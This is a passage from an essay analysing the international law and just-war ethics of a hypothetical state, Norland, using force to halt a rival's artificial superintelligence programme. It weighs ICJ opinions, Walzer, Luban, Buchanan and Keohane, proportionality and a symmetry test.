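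Having forces and war plans is not necessarily an unlawful threat. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice did not find that possessing them was in itself an unlawful threat, although possession may suggest readiness to use them. The court said that whether it was a threat depended on what use the state had in mind. In the Nicaragua case, the court found that American military exercises near Nicaragua's border did not amount to a threat in the circumstances. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, criticises the law for concentrating on how wars start and how states fight them while neglecting the peacetime preparations that shape them.

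Norland could therefore gather intelligence, train its pilots and draw up plans without clearly breaking the ban on threats. Its legal case would be weaker if it announced that these preparations were meant to stop Sudria's AI programme. Advocates of preparation want such an announcement because a vague threat is easier to misread, but when a halt is imposed rather than agreed, a clearer threat is also more clearly illegal.

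*The International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion in the Nuclear Weapons Cases* notes that advisory opinions are not binding. It also explains that the 14 judges split evenly on one question, which the president settled with his casting vote. The court could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges were discussing which weapons a state may use once it has a right of self-defence. They did not create a right to attack earlier, though a supporter of such a war might find some encouragement in the court's indecision, since ASI could threaten every state's survival.

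### Just war theory and the case against Sudria

An illegal war can still be morally right. The Security Council had not authorised NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, and an independent commission called it illegal but legitimate. Someone who believes that ASI would kill everyone is unlikely to accept Sudria's veto as a reason to let that happen.

Writers on just war usually begin by asking whether the war has a just cause. If a man keeps unstable explosives in a block of flats and the police won't come, his neighbours may reasonably break down his door, even if he wishes them no harm. Sudria's ASI project could likewise be a just cause for force because it endangers people who never agreed to the risk. The argument is weaker if experts disagree about whether ASI could cause a catastrophe, and weaker still if the states using force have ASI projects of their own.

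A just cause does not make everyone in Sudria a fair target. Jeff McMahan, an American philosopher, has argued that people become liable to attack by being morally responsible for an unjust threat. Sudria's leaders and senior engineers might bear such responsibility. But Norland's aircraft would probably have to attack a radar station on the way to the data centre, and a conscript there has done nothing towards building ASI.

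War must also be a last resort and have a reasonable chance of success. These conditions conflict for ASI. Attacks work best early, before Sudria has hidden its chips or copied its models, but early on there is still time for talks, sanctions and safety research. If Norland waits until it has tried everything else, the attack may be hopeless. A government could meet both conditions only during a fairly short period, which it might not recognise. It could at least make a serious offer while there is time, including a halt to its own programme under inspection, because a war that began before anyone had made such an offer would not be a last resort.

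Proportionality applies to the whole war and to each attack. For the war as a whole, Norland would have to count people in countries outside the war who might starve after a nuclear exchange. How that harm compares with the catastrophe the war is meant to prevent depends on the odds discussed earlier.

Each attack must also satisfy the law on the conduct of war, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. This is stricter than Article XII, which makes the duty to limit civilian harm subject to the needs of the mission. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament institute (UNIDIR), points out that civilians at data centres keep their protection in principle, but may lose it if they take a direct part in the fighting.

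The building itself may also be protected. In general, an object is a lawful target only if it contributes to the enemy's military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. A data centre that guides Sudria's missiles meets this test. A commercial laboratory that might accidentally release an ASI probably doesn't, because an accident would not help Sudria fight. Norland would have a stronger legal case for attacking the laboratory if it believed that Sudria could control its ASI and planned to use it as a weapon. But many supporters of a halt want to attack because they think nobody could control an ASI.

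Finally, the decision to go to war must come from a legitimate authority. Norland would claim to act for humanity, but most people would have no say. Its government might not even consult its own parliament. The Center for International Policy reports that the United States described its lethal strikes on boats in the Caribbean as law enforcement to avoid triggering the War Powers Resolution, which limits how long a president can fight without Congress. A president could describe the bombing of a data centre the same way.

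### Who might permit a preventive war

Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, gave the standard modern account in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He thought Webster's *Caroline* standard too strict and argued that a state may strike first if its enemy clearly intends harm and is actively preparing for it, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. He thought Israel met these conditions in 1967, when Egypt had massed troops on the Israeli border. He rejected wars fought only to stop a rival from growing stronger.

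Sudria is actively preparing something, and waiting may be dangerous, but the condition of intent to harm is not met. Walzer later conceded that nuclear weapons might have narrowed the moral gap between pre-emption and prevention, and he mentioned Osirak as a possible example. A supporter of war could argue that ASI narrows it further. But the attack on Osirak, a single reactor in a country without nuclear weapons, was much smaller than a campaign against Sudria would be.

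David Luban, an American philosopher of law, argues in *Preventive War* (2004) that states should not have a general right to wage preventive war. If they did, many pairs of rivals would have grounds to attack each other, and each attack would rest on a guess about the future. He makes an exception for wars against rogue states, which combine militarism, a violent ideology, a record of violence and a growing ability to do harm. He would allow only a rogue state's likely victims to attack it. Sudria's refusal to sign a treaty would not by itself make it a rogue state. If ASI would kill everyone, though, every country would be a likely victim and so would meet Luban's second condition.

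A third view would permit some preventive wars but hold governments accountable for them. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane propose that a state present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to an impartial inquiry after the war. The state would have to pay compensation if the inquiry found that it had been wrong, and the Council members that had opposed it would face penalties if it had been right. If the Council failed to act, a coalition of democracies could authorise the war under similar rules.

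Requiring several governments to agree before any of them attacks would reduce the risk of a mistaken attack. Suppose five governments each have an independent 5 percent chance every year of wrongly concluding that a rival's project will kill everyone. If each may attack on its own judgment, the chance of at least one mistaken attack within ten years is 92 percent (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If three of the five must agree in the same year, the chance falls to about 1 percent. The real improvement would be smaller, because allies share intelligence and can make the same mistakes, as they did over Iraq in 2003.

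The checks could also prevent action against a real danger. If each government has a 70 percent chance of recognising such a danger, at least one of the five will almost certainly do so, but the chance that at least three will is only 84 percent. Someone who expects extinction will find the remaining 16 percent risk of inaction very hard to accept.

Article XII contains a small part of Buchanan and Keohane's scheme, in that the Executive Council reviews each attack afterward. The online version, If Anyone Builds It's *Article XII*, also requires a report to a conference of all the members. But no outside body has to approve an attack first.

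The full scheme would not work well for an imposed halt. Sudria could veto the war in the Council, and Beijing would see a coalition of democracies as the United States and its friends. The inquiry would also struggle to judge whether the danger had been real. Inspectors in Iraq could look for weapons and report that there were none, but those searching the ruins of Sudria's data centre might learn only that engineers had been training a forbidden system. They could not establish that it would have escaped and killed anyone. Norland could never be proved wrong about the danger, so the threat of having to pay compensation would hardly restrain it.

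### When the stakes are extinction

Critics worry that if preventing extinction justifies risking nuclear war, it might also justify assassinating engineers or torturing them for passwords. Article XII forbids much less extreme conduct, such as using ASI as a pretext for regime change, but someone who considers only the chance of survival would abandon that limit whenever following it lowered that chance.

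Walzer accepts that a danger can override ordinary moral rules if it is both exceptionally terrible and close. He calls this a "supreme emergency" and gives the example of Britain in 1940 and 1941, when it had few ways to hurt Germany except by bombing its cities. He thinks the bombing might have been excusable while a Nazi victory seemed close, but not later in the war, when Britain had other ways to fight. An uncontrollable ASI would be terrible enough, but experts disagree about whether it is close.

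Supporters can reply that high stakes do not make every measure useful. Torturing an engineer may produce a false password, and assassinating some engineers would drive the rest into hiding. Supporters can also defend fixed limits by arguing that frightened governments make mistakes, and that Sudria will never trust an enemy who recognises no limits. I find no flaw in the general idea, but it has an awkward consequence for an imposed halt.

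If governments can't be trusted to decide on their own when to torture, they also can't be trusted to decide on their own when to attack a nuclear power.

Both sides may also believe that humanity's survival is at stake. Norland's leaders may think that only war can prevent extinction, while Sudria's think that nuclear war is the most likely way for humanity to destroy itself. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a related danger. When several people can each take a drastic step alone, the one who most overestimates its value tends to take it. A government that starts a war over ASI may therefore be the one that most overestimated the value of war.

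### The symmetry test

A simple way to test a proposed right to attack is to write it without naming any country. Suppose a state may attack another's AI programme if it reasonably believes the programme will produce an uncontrollable ASI and the owner refuses to stop. Since American companies lead the field, China could use this rule to justify bombing laboratories in California before the United States had any reason to bomb China.

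Someone who fears ASI above everything else can accept this. If an American laboratory is about to kill everyone, it doesn't matter to the people it would kill which country destroys it. But the rule must then apply to self-defence too, so if China's attack is justified, American pilots should not shoot down its bombers. Few Americans who support using force would tell those pilots to stay on the ground, and Norland can't expect Sudria's pilots to do so either.

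Those who want to stop only China fail the test. They could argue that the United States is more careful or better governed, but Chinese officials could argue the same about China, and no neutral judge would decide between them.

Mutual threats of sabotage might still restrain both countries, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that they could keep AI development at a low level without any cooperation between governments. Hendrycks and colleagues say that describing MAIM is not advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities, just as analysing nuclear deterrence was not advocating nuclear war. That distinction is fair, because a government can expect its rivals to sabotage it without agreeing that they have a right to. Neither work's account of deterrence establishes such a right.

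Other countries with worse motives can also copy the rule. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that observers believed Iran's drone strikes in March were the first direct military attack on an American hyperscaler, a very large cloud computing company. If the United States claimed a right to bomb data centres for what they might produce in a few years, Iran could claim the same right when it next attacked one, and would no longer need to cite Amazon's support for the American military.

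Norland would have a stronger case if it had already stopped its own programme and admitted foreign inspectors. Sudria would then have no forbidden work in Norland to attack, and Norland would be asking Sudria to accept only what it had accepted itself. This would answer the charge of hypocrisy, but Norland would still lack the Security Council's permission and good evidence that the war would work.
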